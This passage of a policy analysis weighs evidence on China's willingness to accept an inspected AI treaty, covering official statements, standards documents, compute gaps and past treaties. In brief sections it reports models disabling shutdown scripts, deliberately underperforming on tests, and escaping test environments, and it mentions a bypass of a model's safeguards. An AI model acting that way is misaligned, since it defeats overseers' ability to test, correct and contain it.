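The table ranks the main kinds of source by how far they can speak for the Chinese state.

| Source | Example on AI risk | What an analyst can learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Xi Jinping** | Speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | The general direction of policy |
| **Other top leaders** | Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos, January 2025 | Themes that the leadership wants a particular audience to hear |
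| **Ministries** | The foreign ministry's reply to the American executives, September 2026 | China's position on a current dispute |
| **TC260, a standards body** | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | How regulators and technical experts describe the risk |
| **Affiliated scholars** | Yi Zeng's warnings of human extinction | Ideas that officials may be hearing |

Qiao-Franco and van Beek treat Xi's speeches as an authoritative guide to general policy, but note that he is not directly involved in day-to-day policymaking. Officials copy Xi's phrases into later documents, so a new phrase matters, though negotiators can rarely tell from it what China would sign. A ministry spokesperson has less authority but usually addresses a specific issue.

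State media statements are harder to interpret because the government can disown them. In late August, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster demanded proof, before any "substantive" talks, that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) treats this as China's condition, but it was probably closer to a complaint, because the two governments discussed AI in New York three weeks later, apparently without any such proof.

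Officials also say different things to foreigners and to their own people. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by leaving out international declarations. They read 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in the original languages and compared the risks each side described. The two sides' concerns overlapped at least moderately in every major category except privacy.

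That is decent evidence that China does not raise AI safety only to impress foreigners. It is much weaker evidence about the prospects for a treaty, since two governments can share a worry and both refuse to give anything up to address it. Siddiqui and colleagues also collected their documents in April 2024, before most of the Chinese statements that people now quote.

The most important test of a public statement is whether a government with quite different aims would lose anything by making it. If it would not, the statement is weak evidence of what the government wants. The political scientist James Fearon describes two ways a government can make its words more believable. It can spend something it will not get back, or it can arrange matters so that breaking its word would hurt it. Xi does a little of the second when he gives a speech, because Chinese officials are expected to act on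 what he says. But officials can act on a call for safe AI by writing domestic rules, without accepting anything that foreigners could check.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On July 17, 2026, Xi spoke at the World AI Conference, where China was also celebrating the launch of WAICO. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati notes that Xi had previously made his fullest remarks on AI in closed study sessions of the Politburo, the party's leading body, and that outsiders saw only summaries. The speech is therefore the best public evidence of what Xi wants people to think about AI.

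In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi makes four points. The first is about innovation and open-source AI. The second is about risk. Xi calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". He then asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, took this as criticism of American limits on sharing technology. The third point is about cultural diversity, and in the fourth Xi asks for "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date".

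Xi did not mention a treaty, inspections or limits on development. The omission could mean little, because Chinese leaders often speak in generalities and a conference celebrating a new organisation is an awkward place to propose inspecting its members. But in the same speech Xi was specific about what China would provide, promising 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The lack of any similarly specific commitment to restraint fits the forum reading slightly better than the binding-treaty reading.

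The English text also differs from the Chinese text that Xinhua published. "Consensus-based" could suggest that every state must agree, which would give each one a veto. The Chinese phrase means a framework with broad consensus, which is possible even if one large country objects. In the Chinese text, Xi also asks countries to make the UN's important role a real one, where the English has "recognize" that role. Someone who read only the English would think that Xi cared more about vetoes and less about the UN than the Chinese suggests.

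The English and Chinese versions also differ on how strict regulation should be. In English, Xi wants oversight to be "precise and effective". In Chinese, he says that as AI advances, governments must judge the degree of regulation more precisely. The Chinese wording allows that regulation could be too strict as well as too lax.

The hardest word to translate is *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". Early in the speech, Xi asks how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official translators chose "security", while the newsletter Sinocism chose "safety" in its translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026). Qiao-Franco and van Beek add that the word includes national security. A Chinese official who asks for more *anquan* in AI may mean protection against a model that deceives its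 testers, or against a foreign government that cuts off the supply of chips.

Xi's phrase about broad consensus was not new either. MIRI quotes the premier, Li Qiang, asking for a framework with "broad consensus as soon as possible" at the same conference a year earlier. The standards body TC260 then copied Xi's version into its September framework almost word for word. Because these statements repeat much the same sentence, they are not separate signs of Chinese interest in global rules.

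### What "control" means

Controllability has been a theme of Chinese AI policy for years, but Arcesati warns that officials mean different things by it. They may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A treaty with inspections would not help China maintain political control or favor domestic technology, and foreign inspectors might threaten both.

"Loss of control" is a narrower phrase, and Arcesati thinks Xi probably used it to mean AI systems that misbehave. Xi had raised the idea in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general, and first applied it to AI in particular, as far as is known, in July. Arcesati still doubts that China's leaders share AI safety researchers' worry about misalignment, the danger that a system will pursue goals its developers did not intend. The day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal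 carried an essay that took a broader view of human control, which included protecting human judgment and power in an age of AI. A government with that worry might write rules about which decisions people must make themselves, but it would have less reason to limit how capable a model can become.

The phrase "inherent and secondary risks" is a clue to Xi's meaning. Arcesati suggests that "inherent" could refer to flaws in how developers design models. Xiaomeng Lu also finds the phrase important, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches or mention it only briefly. Lu adds that Xi had spoken about AI safety at greater length at a science conference a few days earlier.

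TC260 uses the same two terms, but its definitions make the clue less useful. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists models that deceive evaluators or refuse instructions as inherent risks, but it also lists foreign export controls, which it describes as a threat to the supply of chips and software. It classes AI escaping human control altogether as a secondary risk, alongside harm to society and the environment. TC260 published this version two months after the speech, so Xi may not have had its categories in mind. But the phrase is broad enough to cover American chip policy as well as rogue AI.

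The other contributors to the DigiChina forum focus on what might follow from the speech. Kendra Schaefer expects tighter regulation at home, with more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, describes the leaders' careful language in Shanghai as guidance for companies to interpret. Johanna Costigan thinks the speech was meant for developing countries, not Washington. Lu, the most hopeful about diplomacy, sees a possible opening to discuss safety with the United States. None of them describes the speech as an offer to accept limits.

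### A memo of favourable quotations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence by international agreement. Many Americans reject that idea because they believe China would never take part. MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* responds to them by collecting statements that, in MIRI's view, show that China wants to coordinate.

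The statements cited in MIRI's memo make it hard to argue that nobody in the Chinese government takes the danger seriously, or that China refuses even to talk. Ding warned in Davos against "reckless competition among countries" and offered to discuss "robust rules" with all countries under the UN. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI gives sources for these statements, and it corrects mistakes. The October version of the memo fixed the founding date of China's AI safety institute, which was wrong in the April 2026 version.

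None of the official statements in the memo offers to admit inspectors, cap the computing power used for training or slow down a Chinese company. Ding's phrase about robust rules comes closest, but Ding did not say what the rules would be.

MIRI's purpose also affects what it leaves out. Its memo quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but omits the next sentence, in which Xi objects to overstretching national security. MIRI last updated the memo a month after Chinese ministries attacked the American executives' call for a slowdown, but the memo does not mention those replies. Someone who read only the memo would expect Beijing to have welcomed the call.

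The strongest language in the memo comes from people who cannot commit China to anything. Eight of its 13 entries concern Chinese leaders, officials, TC260 or declarations that China supported. The other five concern scholars or the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The words "extinction" and "existential" appear only in those five.

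The scholars also differ in authority. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chairs a national expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up in 2019. Yi Zeng, a member of that committee, speaks much more freely. Zeng signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, and has said that a superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants". At a discussion with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Zeng said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Xue, according to MIRI's extract, said that existing agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. Xue probably has better access to officials, and Xue's remark is also the one that a cautious official could repeat.

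It is hard to tell how much officials listen to either of them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* concludes that many academic debates about AI governance seem to have limited influence on policy. But Xue, Yi and the computer scientist Andrew Yao all help to lead CnAISDA, which represents China abroad, and the government could have chosen other people if it found their warnings embarrassing.

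Scholars also adjust to their audience. MIRI cites an April 2025 article in which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called for cooperation against "the existential risks of AI". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reports that Xiao told a Chinese newspaper in September 2026 that Dario Amodei wanted restrictions on Chinese companies to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage. In June, in a Chinese-language report from Tsinghua, Xiao had again presented AI safety as an area for cooperation between the two countries. Xiao need not have changed views, because a person can believe both that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is using the danger to sell its products. Global Times' readers see mostly the second belief, which does not appear in MIRI's account.

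### What the standards body wrote

TC260 is the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. It published the third version of its AI safety governance framework on September 14, 2026, with guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits the framework to "the Chinese government", which makes it sound more binding than it is, because TC260's guidelines are voluntary. Geopolitechs describes the guidelines as the regulator's way of keeping its influence without issuing new binding rules.

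The description of the danger has become more concrete with each version. In 2024 TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that would gather resources, copy itself and seek power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. In the 2025 version, TC260 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. It also called for more consensus on tackling the risk jointly, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found more about catastrophic risks and open-source models in the 2025 version than in the first.

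In 2026 TC260 switched to the present tense, writing that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. It said people should watch whether the technology will advance beyond their ability to predict and control it. One passage describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, or deliberately did worse when they recognised a test. TC260 also describes a model that broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score, which is probably a reference to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

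MIRI quotes TC260's passage on self-improvement but not two others that would have served its purpose at least as well. In those, TC260 asks for prompt measures against risks to "human survival and development" and for research on shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. A negotiator seeking a treaty could ask the Chinese side what those guidelines should include.

The same page of principles also supports the opposite reading. TC260 calls AI innovation and development the "first priority" and, within that priority, makes safety the starting point for governance. It recommends supervised trials that leave developers room to make and correct mistakes. It names WAICO as a suitable platform for international cooperation. It does not propose foreign inspections or a ceiling on capabilities, though a technical committee would have no authority to offer either.

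### How near Beijing thinks the danger is

The reading that China wants a binding treaty is more plausible if its leaders think loss of control over AI could come soon, because few governments would accept foreign inspectors to prevent something they didn't expect until 2060.

Xi's remarks and TC260's revisions are some evidence that Chinese authorities take AI risk more seriously than they did, and regulators have begun to write rules. The Straits Times reports that in May the internet regulator and other agencies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave the final decision with the user. A foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law.

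These measures place some burden on companies, but they are designed to let development continue. Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors, and they envisage independent researchers testing open models. Anthropic has advocated putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but Beijing has not proposed this. After Xi's speech, Xinhua wrote in a commentary that making AI trustworthy was not meant to put shackles on its development. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) sums up the official attitude as a belief that AI is powerful but governable.

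Some officials may worry more about capable AI in the hands of an opponent than about loss of control. On September 13 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. A country can respond to that threat by building better AI of its own, which would do nothing to prevent loss of control and might bring it closer.

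China's reaction to the American call for a slowdown at first seems the clearest evidence that it would not make real sacrifices. On September 12 Amodei published an essay arguing that leading AI companies must slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. Two days later Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). A Global Times editorial called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

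However, Amodei's proposal favored the United States. Besides a slowdown, the essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and predicted that such steps would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. Any Chinese government would have rejected that package, even one that badly wanted a treaty.

Guo's words were also milder in Chinese than in English. The Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian news agency, reports that Guo criticised people who spread "threat narratives". It also gives the reporter's question, which mentioned both the slowdown and the claim that a Chinese advantage in AI could endanger American national security. Guo may have been rejecting that claim more than the slowdown. Xinhua's English report leaves the claim out of the question, so Guo seems to be dismissing fear of AI itself. Even the Global Times article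 *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), which accuses the executives of trying to protect their market dominance, accepts that there are legitimate safety concerns for the world to discuss.

Beijing seems to think loss of control is real enough to plan for and to justify modest burdens on Chinese companies. There is no good public evidence that it thinks the danger is near enough to justify slowing development or admitting foreign inspectors. Some leaders may think so but see no point in doing either while American companies carry on. Their public statements would look much the same whether or not they held this view.

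### How far a statement should change the odds

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a piece of evidence should count. For each of the four readings, the analyst estimates how likely the evidence would be if that reading were true, then multiplies this by the probability they gave the reading beforehand. Dividing each result by the sum of all four gives the new probabilities.

Suppose an analyst starts by giving each reading a 25% probability. The likelihoods in this table are invented for illustration, and each piece of evidence is applied separately to the starting probabilities.

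| | Binding treaty | Forum | Direct deal | Catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Likelihood of a call for UN governance | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **Probability after the call** | 27% | 28% | 21% | 24% |
| Likelihood of an offer to open Chinese data centres to inspection | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| **Probability after the offer** | 61% | 6% | 31% | 2% |

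The call for UN governance does little to show which reading is right, because a Chinese government would probably make it under any of them. The offer of inspections is strong evidence for the binding-treaty reading. It would be fairly unlikely even on that reading, since a government that wanted a treaty might save the offer for the negotiations, but it would be ten times less likely on the forum reading and thirty times less likely on the catch-up reading.

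Beijing does not appear to have made such an offer in public. With the same numbers, the lack of a public offer should lower the probability of the binding-treaty reading from 25% to about 20% and raise that of the catch-up reading to about 28%. This is only moderate evidence against China wanting a treaty.

Chinese officials repeat an approved line, as Li, Xi and TC260 did with "broad consensus", so a tenth call for UN governance adds almost no evidence to the first. Treating ten such calls as independent evidence would wrongly raise the forum reading to about 55% and lower the direct-deal reading to below 3%. The collection of friendly statements in MIRI's memo should also barely affect the odds, because anyone who searched several years of a large government's statements could probably find a dozen friendly ones, whatever that government wanted.

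An offer of inspections could also carry little risk for China, depending on its terms. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev proposed at the UN that all countries disarm completely within four years, and the Soviet Union risked little because nobody expected the West to agree. China could offer to open its data centres if the United States opened all of its own first. If the probability of China making that offer were 0.5 under the binding-treaty reading and 0.3 under each of the others, the offer would raise the probability of the binding-treaty reading only from 25% to about 36%.

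### Acts that would separate the readings

Better evidence would come from acts that a government with other aims would avoid. Some examples are:

- **China admits inspectors to a large data centre on a trial basis, without waiting for the United States.** This would favour the binding-treaty reading if the inspectors came from many countries or an international body, and the direct-deal reading if China admitted only Americans. Beijing could choose a showcase site, so the evidence would be stronger if the inspectors picked it.
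- **China submits a draft treaty to the UN with checks that cover its own companies.** A government that wanted only forums would be unlikely to risk having other countries accept the draft.
- **Chinese regulators hold back a commercially important model because it escaped a test.** In August a model called Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Delaying a model like that would show that Beijing will give up some progress to prevent loss of control, though it would not show that it wants a treaty.
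- **China lets a foreign institute test a leading model before release.** This would cost less than opening a data centre, but it would still expose abilities and weaknesses that a government intent only on catching up would prefer to hide.
- **China blocks a proposal in WAICO to make members report serious AI accidents.** This would favour the forum reading over the binding-treaty reading. If China made the proposal itself, the forum reading would lose some support.
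- **China agrees on safety tests with Washington and refuses to discuss them at the UN.** This would favour the direct-deal reading.
- **China rejects a verified limit that would leave it time to catch up.** This would support the catch-up reading only if the offer was serious and came without new chip controls.

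## Whether a two-power order would leave China dependent on the United States

China's best public AI models are a few months behind American ones, but the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power. A two-power order could therefore be a partnership of near-equals or one in which China usually has to give way.

An American lead in AI would reduce China's effective sovereignty only if Washington turned it into pressure that Beijing could not resist. Washington might do so by withholding chips or models, hacking Chinese networks, gaining a military advantage, or pulling so far ahead that China could not refuse its demands.

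### How far behind China is

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Other tests give longer gaps, especially for hacking. The table adds figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by an American research group, from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, and from an undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*

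| | Date | Gap | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General ability (Raschka)** | December 2026 | About 3 months | Benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis |
| **General ability (Epoch AI)** | May 2026 | 4 months on average | An index that combines many benchmarks |
| **General ability (*How far behind are open models?*)** | After January 2025 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones | 17 benchmarks |
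| **Cyber ability (Epoch AI)** | October 2026 | 6–7 months | A similar index for cyber tests |
| **Cyber ability (AISI)** | 2026 | 4–7 months | The institute's own evaluations |

These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. They are a reasonable guide to China's position because the leading open models are Chinese, but they leave out any better models that Chinese companies keep closed.

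The gap is longer on private tests, probably because developers can train on public questions, sometimes by accident, which raises a model's score without making it more capable. The three-month estimate may therefore understate how far China is behind.

Comparing public models also understates the American lead if American laboratories hold back their best work for longer than Chinese ones do. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a select group and later released Fable, a version with more safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic, the US government and others had spent weeks testing those safeguards, so even Fable was not new when the public got it.

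If *p* is the public gap, *h*<sub>US</sub> the time that American laboratories hold a model back and *h*<sub>CN</sub> the time that Chinese ones do, then

real gap = *p* + *h*<sub>US</sub> − *h*<sub>CN</sub>

If Chinese models come out three months after comparable American ones, but American laboratories wait five months before releasing a model and Chinese laboratories wait one, the real gap is seven months. Outsiders do not know how long either side waits, but Chinese companies that publish models to win customers have a reason to release them quickly.

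Computing power is harder to compare. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022. In October 2026 it put the American share of the world's AI computing power at 72% and China's at about 10%, including Chinese-made chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the United States about 75% and China 15%, but it counted only the large computing clusters in its dataset. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned.

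The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about a third of China's total, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even doubling China's share would leave it far behind.

### Dependence on foreign chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, cannot yet replace foreign suppliers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million much more powerful ones. Huawei's chips would have the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's would have that of about 23 million, roughly 26 times as much.

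Some of Huawei's chips also need foreign parts. By Epoch AI's estimates, about a third of this year's units use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more powerful version of the H100. American officials began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank CFR, warned that sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028.

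Actual sales look much smaller. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family in the quarter ending October 25, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. At a hypothetical $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips. Nvidia then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why, so the US government, the Chinese government or Nvidia itself could have made the decision.

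On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department closed another route. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, as AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads* (2026), another Reuters story, explains. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main changes:

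- Suppliers need an American licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equal to about 760 H100s.
- Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence, or they may face restrictions later.
- Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence, unless the data centre belongs to an American company.

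Online shops and social media companies can keep some of their access.

The Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent had led the September talks on AI, so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that the dialogue offered no protection against new controls. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (*China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

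Washington has mostly used the controls to slow China down rather than to make it obey, so "coercion" is not quite the right word. The chips already in China keep working after a cut-off, which gives Beijing time to find other suppliers or retaliate. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing promised "necessary measures" after the November rule, as a deadline approached in a minerals deal. Trump's decision to allow H200 sales suggests that Washington will trade access for something it wants.

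There is little sign that the chip controls have given Washington power over Chinese policy. They matter more for the future, because with fewer chips China would be less able to defend itself against hacking or respond to a breakout.

### Access to American models

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could cut off a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 that barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, and ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) confirms that it did.

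Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It objected that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after about two weeks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

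Few people in China could have lost anything directly, because Anthropic already restricted its products there. The order is better evidence of what could happen to countries that rely on American models, including American allies. China is in a stronger position because it has its own models and can run them on machines it controls.

Chinese developers may still depend on American models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao 2026) cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap between the two countries' models through 2027. If so, Chinese models are close to the frontier partly because of access that American companies are trying to end.

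### Exposure to American hacking

An AI model better at hacking than China's could give Washington more direct leverage over China. American hackers could use it to find software flaws at a Chinese ministry or power company that China's own models would miss. The United States could then read Chinese officials' messages during a negotiation, or threaten to cut off a city's electricity in a crisis. With a lead of six or seven months, it would have that long to exploit such flaws, and hackers who broke in during that time might keep their access after China caught up.

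American defenders can also get help sooner. In late June, before lifting its other restrictions, the US government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove reports, while Chinese banks had no such offer.

China benefits when Americans repair software that both countries use, but attackers can also learn from a repair where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

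That experiment also suggests that China could hit back. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models have closed much of the gap and that governments can no longer keep these abilities away from hostile users. Uren is mainly addressing whether access restrictions can work, and a widely available ability can still be much stronger in American hands. But if each country can badly damage the other's power grid, neither can easily dictate terms by threatening to do so.

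Retaliation is less useful against spying because the other side keeps what it has learned. A cyber gap of the present size would therefore probably give the United States better information about China than China has about the United States, but not control over Chinese decisions.

### Military inferiority and breakout

The US Bureau of Industry and Security described its October 2023 chip rules as part of an effort to stop China buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". This is evidence of what Washington intended, but there is no good public measure of how far behind China's military AI is. Military strength also depends on ships, missiles and trained people as well as the quality of AI models, and China builds far more ships than the United States does.

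China's nuclear weapons limit what the United States could gain from an ordinary military advantage. The United States could not use that advantage to dictate China's domestic policy without risking nuclear war, but it might force China to give up on taking control of Taiwan. China's leaders would regard giving up as a loss of sovereignty, even though Taiwan has its own government.

An American breakout in AI could remove the protection China gets from its nuclear deterrent, for example if American AI could find China's missiles and submarines or disable the networks that command them. China would then have to take American demands on any subject much more seriously, and it could suddenly lose most of its effective sovereignty.

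No public evidence shows that the United States is close to this. The main reason for concern is its advantage in computing power. If both countries had equally good automated AI researchers, the United States could run about seven times as many. It might not need a national project to do so, because its largest cloud companies each own so much computing power.

Public models are more reassuring for China. The gap between American and Chinese public models has not clearly widened, as it should have if a small lead grew quickly by itself. Epoch AI estimated the gap at around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's December estimate, which uses a different method, is about three. The gap could still be growing between the laboratories' unreleased models, which these estimates do not cover.

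Under a duopoly without inspections, China would have to guess what American companies had built but not released. The payoff example depended on the chance of an American breakout, so that risk matters most in deciding whether China should accept a duopoly. A negotiated duopoly would reduce the risk only if it let China check for unreleased American systems.

### The case that China would be an equal

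Someone in Beijing could accept most of this and still prefer a duopoly. If China is only three months behind, the United States would have to use any advantage in models almost at once, against a country that would soon have something similar. That argument is good if the real gap is close to the public one, but much weaker if the gap is nearer to a year or if the United States can use its extra chips to make the same model far more useful.

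A two-power arrangement would also give China a veto, which would be weaker in a larger body. The other members of WAICO could already outvote China, and if the United States joined a broad treaty, it could form a majority with its allies against China.

In a two-power arrangement, China's veto would cover joint rules but not actions the United States took on its own. The United States did not need China's consent for the November chip rule or the June order, and it would not need it to build a more powerful model unless an agreement already restricted it. China could also keep a veto in a broad treaty that left serious penalties to the UN Security Council, where it is a permanent member. But the United States has a veto there too, so it could block penalties for its own cheating.

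American pressure may also be making China less dependent. According to Tao, Chinese analysts told Global Times that tighter controls could limit access to advanced computing but speed up the move to domestic chips. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, says in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to be used to train them.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite pictures to track a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's chips. Its estimated computing power rose from the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. But that is only 7% of the computing power at the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

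Chinese developers also seem to use domestic chips partly because they have to. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects them to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China was still 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in semiconductor supply.

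However, China would no longer depend on American suppliers once it made enough chips to run its economy, government and defences. It could reach that point even while the overall gap in computing power with the United States kept growing. Washington would then gain little by threatening to cut off supplies, but China would remain exposed to American hacking and to a breakout.

### Measurements that would decide it

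These measurements would show whether China's closeness in models or its shortage of computing power matters more:

| | Duopoly of equals | China as junior partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress after a cut-off in foreign chips and memory** | The model gap stays about the same | The gap widens within a year or two |
| **Gap between the best unreleased models** | Close to the public gap | Several months longer |
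| **Time Chinese defenders need to find and fix flaws that the best American model can find** | Days or weeks | Months |
| **Effect of AI-run research on the gap** | The gap stays steady or shrinks | Each generation of models widens it |
| **Concessions in disputes over technology** | Both sides give way about equally | China gives way much more often |

The November rule will partly show how a cut-off would affect China. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until about February 17, 2027, to get American licences. If many don't get them and Chinese models fall further behind during 2027, that would suggest China's position depended heavily on computing power that Washington could take away. If Chinese models stay about three months behind, the case for self-reliance will look much stronger, unless smuggling has replaced the lost computing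 power.

China could best judge the danger of a breakout from the gap between unreleased American and Chinese models, but that gap is the hardest to measure from outside. Both governments could learn its size if companies in both countries had to report the abilities of their best internal models and let outsiders test them.

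## How China has treated binding and inspected agreements

China accepts some loss of legal sovereignty when a treaty serves its interests well enough. Foreign inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants since the late 1990s, and China has changed its trade rules after losing cases before international judges. But it has refused to let outsiders limit its nuclear forces or rule on its maritime claims, and Chinese leaders might put advanced AI in the same category. Beijing does not appear to have let foreigners test a Chinese company's unreleased AI models.

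| | Is it binding on China? | Who can check? | What China gave up | What China gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty** | Yes, since 1992 | International inspectors, at civilian sites that China offers | The right to help other countries get nuclear weapons | Legal recognition as a nuclear power, and a ban on Japanese and South Korean weapons |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | Yes, since 1997 | International inspectors | Chemical weapons, and some secrecy at its chemical plants | The same limits on rivals, and Japanese help with old weapons |
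| **Border forces agreement** | Yes, signed in 1997 | Officers from the other parties | Freedom to mass troops near the former Soviet border | The same limits on Russia |
| **World Trade Organization (WTO)** | Yes, since 2001 | No inspectors, but panels judge complaints | Some control over tariffs, subsidies and export limits | Secure access to foreign markets |
| **Nuclear test ban** | Signed in 1996, never ratified | Monitoring stations, but no on-site inspectors yet | Further nuclear tests, in practice | Similar American restraint |
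| **South China Sea award** | Yes, but China rejects it | Nobody | Nothing | Freedom to press its claims |
| **Nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia** | No agreement exists | Nobody | Nothing | Freedom to enlarge its arsenal |

### Treaties that China accepted

For more than twenty years China attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a plot by the United States and the Soviet Union, which had drafted it, to keep their nuclear monopoly, but it joined in 1992. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a bomb before 1967. China had done so in 1964, so it joined with the same status as the two countries that drafted the treaty.

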